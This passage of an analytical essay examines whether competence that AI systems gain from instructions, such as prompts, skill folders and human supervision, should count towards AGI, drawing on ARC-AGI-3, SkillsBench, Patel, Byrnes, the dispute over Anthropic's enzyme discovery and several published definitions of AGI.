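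Price also matters in judging the result. ARC Prize reported that the best entry in its 2025 competition on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% at 20 cents per task, under strict computing limits. Land's system scored three times as high at nearly 200 times the cost per task. Someone who values efficiency as much as Chollet does could reasonably prefer the cheaper system.

### Work that comes with a brief

Most people's work begins with somebody telling them what to do. The clerk at the expenses desk, for example, was told how to do the job and didn't have to work it out by trial and error. A test of generality that gives no instructions therefore covers only some of the ways a system might learn a task.

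*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, treats broad knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems as separate challenges, because models that scored over 90% on many parts of MMLU, an exam-style test, still scored below 20% on ARC-AGI-2. Land's result and others have since passed 20% on ARC-AGI-2, but the earlier gap shows that a model can know a great deal and still be poor at finding a new rule.

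The reverse may now be happening. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra on office assignments, such as finding what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport from its expenditure reports. The model answered 62.5% of these questions correctly on all five attempts, so it was not fully dependable even when told exactly what to look for, despite a reported 100% on games that explain nothing. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because ARC games don't require five successes in a row. A model that gets each question right 91% of the time, independently, would get all five attempts right on about 62% of them. The commentator thezvi still found, in *AI #197*, that the model had the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness".

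ARC Prize considers Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of AGI, because the games, unlike most of the world, have fixed rules and definite endings. EconoTimes (2026) adds that Astra's two scores don't show whether the model meets OpenAI's own standard for AGI, which concerns economically valuable work.

I still think the ARC-AGI-3 results count heavily against the comparison with a laptop. The sceptic explained a language model's breadth by saying that somebody works out each task and puts the solution into the prompt. Here, neither the prompt nor the Provider Adapter contains a solution. Training may have supplied a good deal, including practice on similar puzzles, and nobody outside the companies can check how much. But the designers made each private game differ from the public ones and from existing video games, so training is unlikely to have supplied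 its particular rules.

Withholding instructions also tests a skill that instructed work requires, because no instructions cover every case. The expenses rule doesn't cover two receipts for one headset, for example, so the clerk has to work out for herself what is going on. Unlike the player, though, she can ask someone, which is often the best thing a new employee can do. The player has nobody to ask, so the benchmark doesn't test knowing when to ask. The player can also experiment freely, because a wrong click uses up only one action and most levels can be restarted. A clerk who approved claims at random to see which ones Maria objected to would eventually learn the rule, but the firm would lose money on her mistakes.

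## Systems in use: stored instructions, lost lessons and disputed credit

The player in ARC-AGI-3 gets no instructions, but firms that use language models usually write down how they want a job done, store the text, and have their software give it to the model whenever the job comes up. They have little choice, since the model keeps nothing from earlier conversations. The stored text is partly like software and partly like a manual for new staff.

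### Prompts that developers keep

Liang, Lin and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had built software around prompts for *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2025). They count a prompt as a program if it takes varying inputs and runs inside an application. The expenses rule in a firm's claims system therefore qualifies, but a question Maria types once about a single claim doesn't.

The 17 men and three women worked at universities, large technology companies and start-ups, or on projects of their own. They had a median of 8.5 years' programming experience and had written a median of ten such prompts, for jobs like summarising voice memos, testing software and controlling robots. In 45-minute interviews, each developer explained how they had made their most recent one, and 17 of the 20 opened the prompt.

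The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from the data instead of testing a hypothesis. They labelled the transcripts line by line, grouped the labels into categories, and looked for further participants whose experience might contradict what they had found so far. After 14 interviews they were learning nothing new, but they did six more to make sure. They sent their findings out for comment, and the nine people who replied broadly agreed.

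Much of the work resembled ordinary programming. The developers split large tasks among several prompts, tested each prompt alone and then all of them together, and often tracked versions with the same tools they used for code.

But faults in a prompt were harder to find. When code gives a wrong result, a programmer can pause it at a chosen line and inspect the values. The developers couldn't do that with a prompt, so some tried changes at random until the fault went away. Adding a requirement could make the model ignore an older one. In one case, a minor change of model version broke almost everything, and the team had to rewrite many of its prompts. Eleven of the 20 developers said they weren't always confident that they understood how the model would behave.

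Some of their techniques would make no sense in code. One developer wanted explanations of software that a sixth grader, a child of about 12, could follow. When they came out too long, the developer added that sixth graders don't really like reading, and the explanations got shorter. This presumably worked because the model had learned from its training text how people write for reluctant readers. A human writer would also have understood the hint. Another developer, however, found that writing prompts was unlike talking to a person, because the model needed more specific instructions than people, who can infer what is left unsaid.

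Liang and colleagues recruited participants partly through their own acquaintances, and developers have since replaced most of the models involved. Liang and colleagues expect prompts to become less fragile as models improve, but they think small details will still matter because natural language is ambiguous no matter how good the model is.

### Skills written by people and by models

Developers now often store instructions as "agent skills". An agent here is a model whose harness lets it act, for instance by running commands and editing files. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) define a skill as a reusable package of files for a class of tasks. One file must contain instructions in natural language, and the others may hold scripts, templates, reference material or worked examples. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and by the spring of 2026 the researchers had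 collected about two million skills, including some duplicates.

The skill for the expenses desk might be a folder with the 50-euro rule, a paragraph on split receipts, and a short script that adds up each employee's claims for the week. The harness first shows the model only a brief description of each folder. When a claim comes in, the model picks the expenses folder, reads the instructions into its prompt, and runs the script if the instructions call for it.

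*SkillsBench* tests whether such folders help. It has 87 tasks from eight fields, including finance, cybersecurity and office work, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Li and colleagues ran 18 combinations of model and harness on every task, aiming for three attempts with the skill and three without. Automatic checks decided whether each attempt passed. Human-written skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

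A system that already does well has less room to improve, so they also calculated what share of the remaining failures the skills removed:

*g* = (pass rate with skills − pass rate without) / (1 − pass rate without).

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the company's Codex harness, rose from 46.8% to 66.5%, so *g* = 0.197/0.532, or 37%. The average for all 18 combinations was 25.5%.

A skill had to provide expertise for a whole class of problems and could not give the solution to any one of them. Contributors drew on public material or their own experience, and automatic checks rejected skills that contained a task's file names, numbers or expected outputs. An agent without the skill therefore gets roughly the goal, while an agent with the skill also gets a method. The rise of 16.6 points is a rough estimate of how much a written method helps these systems.

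However, not all of that came from reading instructions. On one task, detecting intruders in a computer network, the pass rate went from zero to 81.5%. The researchers found that the skills behind the ten largest gains included ready-made scripts with suitable settings, and details of the file formats that the checks would accept. A script is a program in the strict sense, and an agent that runs one gets credit for finding and using it but little for the method. Li and colleagues also point out that a skill lengthens the prompt, and that they haven't yet compared skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

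The most comprehensive skills helped least, raising pass rates by only 0.7 points, compared with 19.0 for compact skills and 21.5 for those of standard length. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with a skill than without one. Typically, the skill prescribed one elaborate procedure without mentioning when something simpler would do, and the agent abandoned a better approach of its own to follow it.

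On three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write the skills itself and then do the task with them:

| Model and harness | Pass rate without skills | Change with human-written skills | Change with model-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

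The models gained from a method only when a person had supplied it, which looks like strong support for the sceptic, but the results have several causes. Sometimes the model wrote confident nonsense and followed it. In other cases it never opened the skills it had written, or wrote them instead of working on the task. It also had to write them before it had tried the task, so the experiment doesn't show how well a model can write down what it has learned from practice.

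The loss also differs between versions of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey, reports that model-written skills lowered the pass rate by an average of only 1.3 points in an earlier version with 86 tasks and seven combinations. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against comparing results across versions, because the current set shares only 79 tasks with an earlier set of 86, and some of the shared tasks have changed.

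In the benchmark's normal set-up, the agent starts with a few relevant skills. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) made this harder, using 84 of the tasks and a collection of 34,000 skills. The agent performed best when the researchers told it to load the right skills. Its performance dropped when it had to decide whether to load them, and dropped again when the researchers added irrelevant skills. So people contribute partly by choosing which instructions apply.

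### The saxophone pupil

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast about AI, thinks that no stored text can replace the way an employee learns. He had spent perhaps a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy his transcripts, choose clips and help him write essays. He rated them five out of ten, and they did not improve. His human editors had become extremely good, mainly by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked.

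Patel gives the example of a child learning the saxophone. She blows into it, hears the sound and adjusts. Suppose her teacher instead sent her away at the first mistake, wrote down what had gone wrong, and gave the notes to another child, who had to play Charlie Parker from them. When that child failed, the teacher would improve the notes for the next. Patel says this could never work, however good the notes became, and that it is the only way users can teach a language model.

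Patel grants that models learn within a session. After he had rewritten several paragraphs of an essay, the model began to make good suggestions for the next one, but it lost this sense of his taste when the session ended. Summaries helped only partly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, summarises long sessions as they run, and it would often undo an improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. A similar process helped GPT-6 Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the rules of a small game are easier to summarise than an editor's taste. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job on the spot as easily as a person does.

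The saxophone analogy overstates the problem. Playing depends on the lips and fingers, which are very hard to describe in words, and each new child in the story is a beginner. A language model starts each new session with the same abilities as before, but without what it was taught in the last one. A fairer comparison would be an agency that sends the firm a different experienced temp every morning. A page of notes about the 50-euro limit and split receipts would let her do most of the day's work, and the gains from human-written skills suggest that it would help a model too.

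Still, after six months a clerk knows which of Maria's rules Maria herself doesn't care about, and picks up much of this without anyone putting it into words. The temp would never learn it that way. Somebody would have to notice it and write it down, and the developers in Liang's study found it hard to predict which of their assumptions needed stating.

In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that retraining could do the same for a model. He thinks people learn on the job mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does when it changes a model's weights in response to rewards. In his view, models are worse at this as a matter of degree, since they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example. He expected fairly simple retraining to solve Patel's podcast problem, and thought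 companies just hadn't made it easy to use.

GPT-4o improved after training on fifty human decisions about cases like the overpriced flour, which gives this reply some support. But someone had to collect those decisions and start the training, which nobody had to do for Patel's editors.

Others also think Patel is too pessimistic. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi is less sceptical than Patel about many of the points he raises. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens losing each conversation to amnesia, but argues that methods for storing new lessons in the weights may be closer than people commonly assume.

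### Could a fixed model become an expert?

Patel's complaint is mostly about preferences and small improvements. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues, more ambitiously, that a model with fixed weights can't develop expertise in a new field the way a person does, no matter what is in its prompt.

Byrnes starts from the fact that language models learn largely by imitating text people have written. Suppose a model of the same type is trained to imitate another program as that program learns the video game Breakout. The program starts out playing at random and changes its own weights over a million rounds until it plays well. The imitator could learn to play as the program did at any given stage, but once its own weights were fixed, it couldn't go on improving as the program would. To do that, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of successive weight changes using only the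 temporary numbers it computes from its prompt. Byrnes thinks the only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it, and a system that runs it is no longer just imitating.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to ideas, using the example of a model trained only on text unconnected with linear algebra and then given several linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. A student would need weeks or months with these books, but her brain would change as she worked, so she would understand matrices by the time she reached the chapter on eigenvectors. The model's weights would stay the same, so it would have to interpret every page from scratch for each word it produced. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't answer hard questions beyond the textbooks or extend the subject.

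Critics reply that a model can write notes for itself. It could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation in words that suit it, and rely on that explanation when it gets to eigenvectors. This would let it build one idea on another without any change to its weights. Byrnes answers that the notes are only more textbook text, and that no text could explain eigenvectors in one reading to a model that has never encountered a matrix. The critics think such a text might exist and that a model could be trained to write it.

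The proofs that language models can be universal machines don't settle this. Byrnes's claim is about what is practical. He accepts that a model could carry out any learning procedure step by step, but says it could do so without understanding anything.

Nobody has tried the linear algebra experiment. The closest thing to it is perhaps the test of GPT-5 on invented grammars. The model's trouble with the largest grammars fits Byrnes's prediction, but it also fits the more ordinary explanation that models lose track of their position in long texts. Byrnes's argument is about the difficulty of learning concepts that depend on one another, as in linear algebra, rather than the difficulty of handling the many entries in a large grammar.

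Even if Byrnes is right, his argument applies only to learning without changes to the weights. He allows that a model can imitate short stretches of learning, such as a person's first month studying an existing branch of mathematics, and he expects researchers to invent systems that learn continually. Companies already release retrained models every few months, so a series of models can learn from use even if no single one does. A technique from February 2026 trains a second network to turn a document into a small adjustment of a model's weights, without the usual slow training. Supporters see this as progress towards continual learning, but Byrnes doubts that it gives a model new ways of thinking as opposed to new information.

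Much of what a clerk learns in the first year is information. A memory file could hold what Maria says about taxis or a particular shop, and a harness could give the model that file with every expense claim. If the firm needs nothing more, the model might do the job well and still be unable to do what Byrnes describes, which is more like a research career than a year of processing expenses.

Few tests exist for either ability. Asawa, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, complains that people in the field talk about how smart agents are but hardly ever about how much they learn. He is designing benchmarks to measure how much agents learn.

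### An enzyme system and a second claim to it

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). It said that Claude had found the system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a defence that bacteria use against viruses, and biologists have turned it into a tool for editing genes.

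According to Financial Express' *Claude discovers new gene-editing tool in 21 hours*, the scientists told Claude to search public databases for interesting reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, that nobody had characterised. Over 21 hours, about 950 agents went through more than 200,000 of these enzymes, narrowed them down to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on the 20 they found most promising. One agent noticed a row of short, evenly spaced repeats in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Beside it were two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and one for an unknown protein.

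Anthropic's scientists made the system in the laboratory and found that the repeats produce distinct short RNAs. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that nobody yet knows what the system does, and that other scientists had not reviewed the results. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic claimed Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the larger system around it.

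Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed the claim within days. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), reprinting a New York Times report, says that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched the team's work. The Turkish newspaper article *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek!* adds that the team had studied the system for four years without publishing its findings, had regularly used Anthropic's models for the last three, and had given them important results about the enzyme. Mestre asked whether Claude had reached its conclusion by its own reasoning or with some help from his team's work.

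Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system. It also said that Claude had not been trained on users' input and that Anthropic's molecular biologists had no access to records of that input. If this is correct, the Copenhagen results could not have reached the agents through Claude's training or through the biologists.

Patel complains that a model loses whatever its users teach it, while Mestre fears that a model kept what it was taught. Both could be right, because a lesson that the current model loses may still reach the next one if the company trains it on old conversations. The lesson may then appear in an answer to another user, with no sign of where it came from.

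The match between the two findings doesn't show that Claude copied, because the agents searched public databases, and two groups that look carefully at the same DNA may well notice the same repeats. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a team at Stanford had independently described a comparable but distinct system. But Anthropic's denial is hard to check from outside. An independent auditor could search the training data for the Copenhagen conversations, or repeat the database search with a model whose training ended before they took place. If that model also picked out the system, there would be much less reason for Mestre's suspicion.

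Under Turing's view of credit, a teacher can claim a pupil's result only if she communicated it. Anthropic's scientists didn't communicate this result, so their instruction gives them no claim to it. By the same test, Mestre's team would have a claim if its results had reached the model. Either way, his team may have known of the system first, but that is a separate question from how Claude found it.

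The instruction supplied more than a goal, because it named the type of enzyme and the kind of database. Claude also knew from published work that CRISPR had first attracted attention as an odd repeat in bacterial DNA. Finding a similar pattern next to a different enzyme required applying a known lesson to an unfamiliar case. Biologists often work this way, and a clerk does the same when she recognises a split receipt from another shop.

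### An intern with supervisors

OpenAI made a broader claim in *Research acceleration* (September 2026), saying that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

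Help Net Security, a news site, reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours. This figure excludes failed tasks. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the system had succeeded at 80% of such tasks and people had intervened in 55% of those successes, it would have completed only 36% of all the tasks alone.

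The three grades of instruction give a way to compare these cases:

| Case | Who supplied the goal | Who supplied the method | Who supplied the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A *SkillsBench* task with a human-written skill | The author of the task | Largely the author of the skill | The agent |
| The enzyme search | Anthropic's scientists | Mostly Claude's agents, within a search the scientists had defined | Claude's agents, according to Anthropic; Mestre asks whether his team's results contributed |
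| OpenAI's research intern | OpenAI's researchers | The system, with an unknown amount of human help | The system, with human help in over half of the longer successes |

People supplied the goal in all three cases, as an employer usually does. It is harder to tell who supplied the method, especially for the research intern, because "intervention" could mean anything from approving a command, which teaches the system nothing, to explaining how to do the experiment.

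*SkillsBench* can at least show what the instructions contributed, because the same agents did the same tasks without them. The other two cases have no such comparison. They are good evidence that a model can do long pieces of work when nobody has spelled out every step. But because they show what a system achieved together with the people around it, they can't show how it would have done with less help or different training.

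Most of the figures also come from companies that sell the systems. Anthropic counted its own agents and described its own instructions, and OpenAI defined the research intern and decided when it had built one. The share of tasks that needed intervention is easier to believe than the announcement, since it doesn't make the company look good.

A human intern also needs a lot of help at first. Her supervisor expects to step in less often each month because she remembers earlier corrections. OpenAI's figure could fall too, but that alone wouldn't show that the system had learned from being corrected. The researchers might have written better instructions, or the company might have trained a new model. To find out, somebody would have to record what each intervention was and whether the same system needed it again.

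## What definitions of general intelligence say about teaching

An agent that needed fewer corrections each month would be learning its job. Some definitions of AGI make that kind of learning the main requirement, while others concern only how well a system does the work, whoever taught it. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived are often using different definitions, which allow different amounts of help from an instructor.

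### Education without brain surgery

The term "artificial general intelligence" became popular around the turn of the century among computer scientists who thought their field had grown too narrow. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that they were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess.

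Deep Blue couldn't apply its skill to any other problem unless people substantially reprogrammed it. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, found the same weakness in Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011. To use Watson's technology in insurance or a call centre, engineers would have to reprogram much of it and people would have to score the relevant data, because educating it would not be enough. Adams and colleagues compared this to operating on a person's brain before every new sort of task.

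They took their goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. In 2005 Nilsson had argued for building general-purpose, "educable" systems that people could teach to do any of the thousands of jobs humans do, rather than automating jobs with special-purpose systems. He proposed to measure progress by an "employment test", the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. The Foresight Institute reprints his sample of 22 jobs, which include paralegal, dishwasher and marriage counsellor. Nilsson expected some colleagues to object that the test was far too difficult. He would respond by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs.

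Nilsson (2008), in the lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, evidently distinguishes education from programming, because the slides list "educating" simple, childlike programs as a separate approach, with Turing's child machine as an example. But they don't explain how to tell the two apart, and a sceptic could say that a laptop is educable too. The slides also quote Turing's remark that a universal machine replaces the engineering of "various machines for various jobs" with the office work of programming one machine. By that standard, a computer can already do any desk job that somebody can spell out completely.

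Adams and colleagues drew that line according to who changes the system. They adapted Laird and Wray's list of requirements, which had called for a fixed structure for all tasks. In the new version, the system may change its own structure dramatically as it develops, but a new task must not require a programmer to change it. The system must also learn incrementally while in use. Adams and colleagues count making good use of help as part of intelligence in their map of progress towards AGI, which draws partly on the work of the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. He studied the difference between what a child can do alone and with help from a parent, teacher or skilled friend.

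Under this rule, typing the expenses policy into a language model counts as education because nobody alters the model. Retraining is closer to brain surgery because people have to collect the data and start the training, as they would have had to for Watson.

Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise contrasted AGI with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one area such as chess or medical diagnosis. The preface to their 2007 book adds that an AGI can learn to solve problems it didn't know about when it was created. This condition excludes hard-coding but not teaching, because a teacher can introduce the problem later. It is hard to apply to language models because their training text covers nearly every subject. For example, that text would cover expenses policies in general, though not one firm's limit of 47.30 euros on odd dates.

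### Judging by results

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify how the system learned the work, so a teacher could have supplied every method. But "autonomous" limits how much help the system can get while working. A clerk who took a long course is autonomous if she now works alone, but not if she still asks a colleague about every claim.

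This distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because it can be taught while it is doing the job. Software adds the 50-euro rule to the prompt for every claim. One could compare this to a clerk rereading the manual, which hardly makes her less autonomous, or to a manager standing behind her and repeating the rule. The comparison with the manual seems fairer as long as nobody has to choose the right page for each claim.

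In a 2023 preprint, *Levels of AGI*, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale from "No AI" through "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". As Scientific American reports, they deliberately judged systems by what they can do, not how they do it. They rated ChatGPT and Gemini as "emerging AGI", meaning they at least match an unskilled person at many non-physical tasks. Those tasks include learning new skills, so being teachable raises a system's rating.

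The preprint doesn't specify which tasks to test or how many a system must do to count as general. The comparison with an unskilled human also leaves open how much a tester may explain. An unskilled person usually needs to be told how to do a job, so a fair tester would presumably tell the machine too.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which requires an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Such an adult has had many years of teaching, so it would be odd to count teaching against a machine's generality. But she also remembers what a colleague explained last month. A system that forgot every lesson overnight would arguably be less versatile, however well it performed on the day it was taught.

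Metaculus, a forecasting website, needed criteria that somebody could check. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market, copies them. A single system has to do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges ask difficult questions designed to expose a computer;
- assemble a one-eighth scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or an equivalent, when equipped with suitable robotic parts and "given human-readable instructions";
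- answer at least 75% of the questions correctly in every part of a large exam-style test, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

Metaculus's criteria explicitly allow an instructor to supply a method, since the system can follow a kit's instructions to assemble a model car. It has to succeed only once and doesn't need to remember how to build the car afterwards. To exclude a bundle of specialised programs, the criteria also require the system to be unified enough to do things like explain its exam answers or report on its progress with the car.

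Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* asks whether the first system to meet Metaculus's criteria will be general enough to be called AGI, since a rigid model might pass without being able to create new capabilities for itself. The market put the chance that the criteria are too weak at 76%, but too few people had traded for the figure to mean much. The worry is still reasonable, because building one car from instructions shows only that a system can follow instructions for a car, and the other three tests don't require it to learn a job.

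### Speed of learning

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would give up the word "general". They argue that humans are specialists who mistake their own range for generality because they can't see what lies outside it. As an example, they note that ordinary computers now play chess far better than Magnus Carlsen, often considered the greatest player ever, and conclude that humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is only much less bad than the rest.

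The paper that proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence sorts definitions of AGI by whether the system must already be able to do its tasks or only be able to learn them, and by which tasks count, from anything at all to important things that humans can do. A system with superhuman adaptable intelligence can learn to exceed humans at anything humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. The paper proposes measuring this intelligence by how fast the system acquires new skills.

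They defend this measure mainly on practical grounds. An evaluator can time how long a system takes to learn a few new tasks, but would need an ever-growing list of tasks to test whether it can already do most valuable work, as OpenAI's definition requires. They are less careful with the definitions they reject. Their table of failures lists OpenAI's wording twice, once credited to Morris and colleagues, with a different fault each time.

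The measure also has a difficulty that anyone at the expenses desk would notice. A laptop acquires payroll in the minute it takes to install the program, which would make it an extremely fast learner. To avoid this result, one has to count the programmer's time, and then it seems fair to count the time of whoever writes instructions for a language model. Suppose a specialist spends *W* hours writing instructions, *n* copies of the system use them, and each copy takes *r* hours to read them. The time per copy is

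*t* = *W*/*n* + *r*.

If *W* is 20 hours, teaching one copy takes 20 hours plus the reading time. With a thousand copies, the specialist's share falls to 72 seconds per copy, so the same system looks slow or fast depending on how many customers it has. Human teachers also spread their work across many pupils when they write a textbook, but nobody would say a pupil learns faster because more people use her textbook. Goldfeder and colleagues give no rule for the teacher's share in their definition or their metric, so they face the same problem as Chollet, whose formula works only after someone decides who counts as a developer.

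### What each definition lets an instructor do

In the table, "yes" and "no" mean that the wording settles the question, and "probably" means that the answer is inferred from the wording. "Retrained" means that people change the system's weights or code for a particular task.

| Definition | Told the goal? | Told the method? | Shown examples? | Retrained for the task? | Must the lesson last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
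| Nilsson, educable systems | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Probably |
| Adams and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Pennachin and Goertzel | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Probably |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably | Probably, before the work starts | Probably, before the work starts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind's levels | Probably | Probably | Probably | Not stated | Not stated |
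| Hendrycks and colleagues | Probably | Probably | Probably | Not stated | Probably |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Metaculus | Yes | Yes, for the model car | Not stated | Not stated | No |

None of these definitions rules out telling the system how to do the task, so they give little support to the sceptic's complaint that a prompt is only a program. A definition that didn't count success achieved by following a given method would have to be more like the ARC-AGI games, where the player is given no method. The definitions differ more over whether the system has to retain what it is taught, and only one restricts retraining.

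### One agent at the desk

Suppose the firm gives GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, a folder for the expenses desk that contains the 50-euro rule and a paragraph on split receipts. The *SkillsBench* experiments included this agent.

Codex meets part of Nilsson's description, because people can teach it many office tasks by writing to it. It would do much worse on his employment test, because at least eight of the 22 jobs in his sample, including dishwasher and roofer's helper, require hands, which Codex lacks. For the same reason, it can't build the Ferrari that the Metaculus criteria require unless somebody connects it to a robot.

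Morris and colleagues already counted the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI on Google DeepMind's scale, so an agent that can also run commands and follow a manual should qualify. Whether it deserves a higher level depends on how well it does on tasks they never listed.

OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at most valuable work, gives the opposite result. On *SkillsBench*, the agent failed a third of its attempts even when given a human-written method. The benchmark doesn't measure how human specialists would do on the same tasks, but the result gives little reason to think the agent outperforms people at most valuable work. OpenAI's own "research intern" was not highly autonomous, since people intervened in over half of its longer successes.

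The agent meets Adams and colleagues' requirement about new tasks, because Maria adds a folder and nobody reprograms anything. There is a less obvious disagreement over whether it meets their requirement to learn incrementally while in use. If the agent is only the model, it doesn't, since its weights stay the same. If the agent includes its files, and it writes down what it finds out about a certain shop, then it does, because it has changed itself without a programmer and the lesson lasts. Under either description, how much better the agent is after six months depends on how good its notes are.

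The agent picks up the rule in seconds, faster than any clerk, but Goldfeder and colleagues' definition also requires it to learn to do the job better than people. Since the rule settles most claims, the agent may not be able to outperform a careful clerk by much except in speed and cost.

### Claims that AGI is already here

In their 2023 magazine essay "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here", Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig treat the ability to take instructions as one mark of generality. On their view, the firm can cite the agent's response to Maria's folder as evidence that the agent is general, though a sceptic would take the folder as evidence that Maria did the thinking.

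Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that AI already has human-level intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues cite their article as an example of the view that language alone can be enough for intelligence. They respond with Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a machine has to make a cup of coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. A person doing this knows only the goal and a general method, and has to find the cups. The test therefore requires both a body and the ability to cope with what the instructions leave out. Having a language model direct somebody else around the kitchen by telephone would test only that ability.

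Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, rejects the commentator Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition, and calls for clearer milestones. Such a model can do most of a task superbly but still need a person to choose the task, supply the background and notice errors. A user who gets good work back may well feel that the model meets OpenAI's definition, but this help counts against it under that definition. Metaculus's criteria would allow much of the help.

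In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, Ng (2026) calls AGI a term of hype and proposes a new version of the Turing test because, he argues, the traditional one can't reliably detect AGI. If he is right, that also weakens the Metaculus criteria, which include a version of the traditional test.

### Should taught competence count?

Those who would count abilities gained through teaching can appeal to the reason people wanted the term "AGI". Deep Blue and Watson needed engineers to adapt them to every new field, and researchers wanted a machine that didn't need this. Nobody can prepare a machine in advance for thousands of jobs, some of which don't exist yet, so a general machine must be able to take on a job when somebody explains it. Language models do this for a wide range of office work. An employer hiring a paralegal doesn't discount her legal training, because a client with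 a contract dispute needs that knowledge wherever it came from.

A sceptic can reply that this makes the machine convenient without making it intelligent, since somebody still has to know how to do the job. That objection is fair when the instructions fully specify the job, but weaker when they don't, as with the expenses desk.

The psychologist Gary Lupyan makes an observation about people that could support discounting taught competence. Children now learn programming and calculus, which nobody could have done a few hundred years ago, but he doesn't think this makes them more intelligent than adults of the past. Humanity has accumulated knowledge and changed what it teaches. If we can infer so little about a child's intelligence from a taught skill, we may be able to infer just as little about a language model from its skills.

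A competence that depends on teachers is also limited by what they know. Nobody can write a skill folder for treating a disease that no doctor understands. Three current models did worse when they wrote their own skill folders before attempting a task than when they had none, so model-written methods can't easily replace human-written ones. A high score on instructed work is therefore weak evidence of whether AI could carry on scientific research without people.

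Defenders of taught competence can accept Lupyan's example. Those children learned calculus because they could be taught it, and people of earlier centuries presumably had the same ability but not the lessons. On this view, the lasting ability is teachability, and the skill is evidence of it. Defenders can also point to GPT-6 Astra, which worked out the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games without being taught them. And if a machine had to succeed where nobody could teach it, Turing's "fair play" would mean requiring the same of people, which would exclude most of the adults whom the definitions use as a standard.

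That is a good objection to the requirement as a definition. It doesn't help much with the sceptic's worry about research, which is about what will happen once the teachers have nothing left to teach. A paralegal's competence is real even though she was taught, but her education doesn't show whether she could found a new branch of law.

### What would happen while Maria was away

Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed about what the systems can do. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, replied to the argument about Carlsen that human brains are extremely general, because they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains have little of any of these and can handle only a tiny part of all possible problems. Both statements can be true, because Hassabis is describing an ideal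 machine, much as the universality theorems describe an ideal transformer, while his critics are describing a person with limited time, memory and data. Their disagreement over whether to call that person general is about the meaning of the word.

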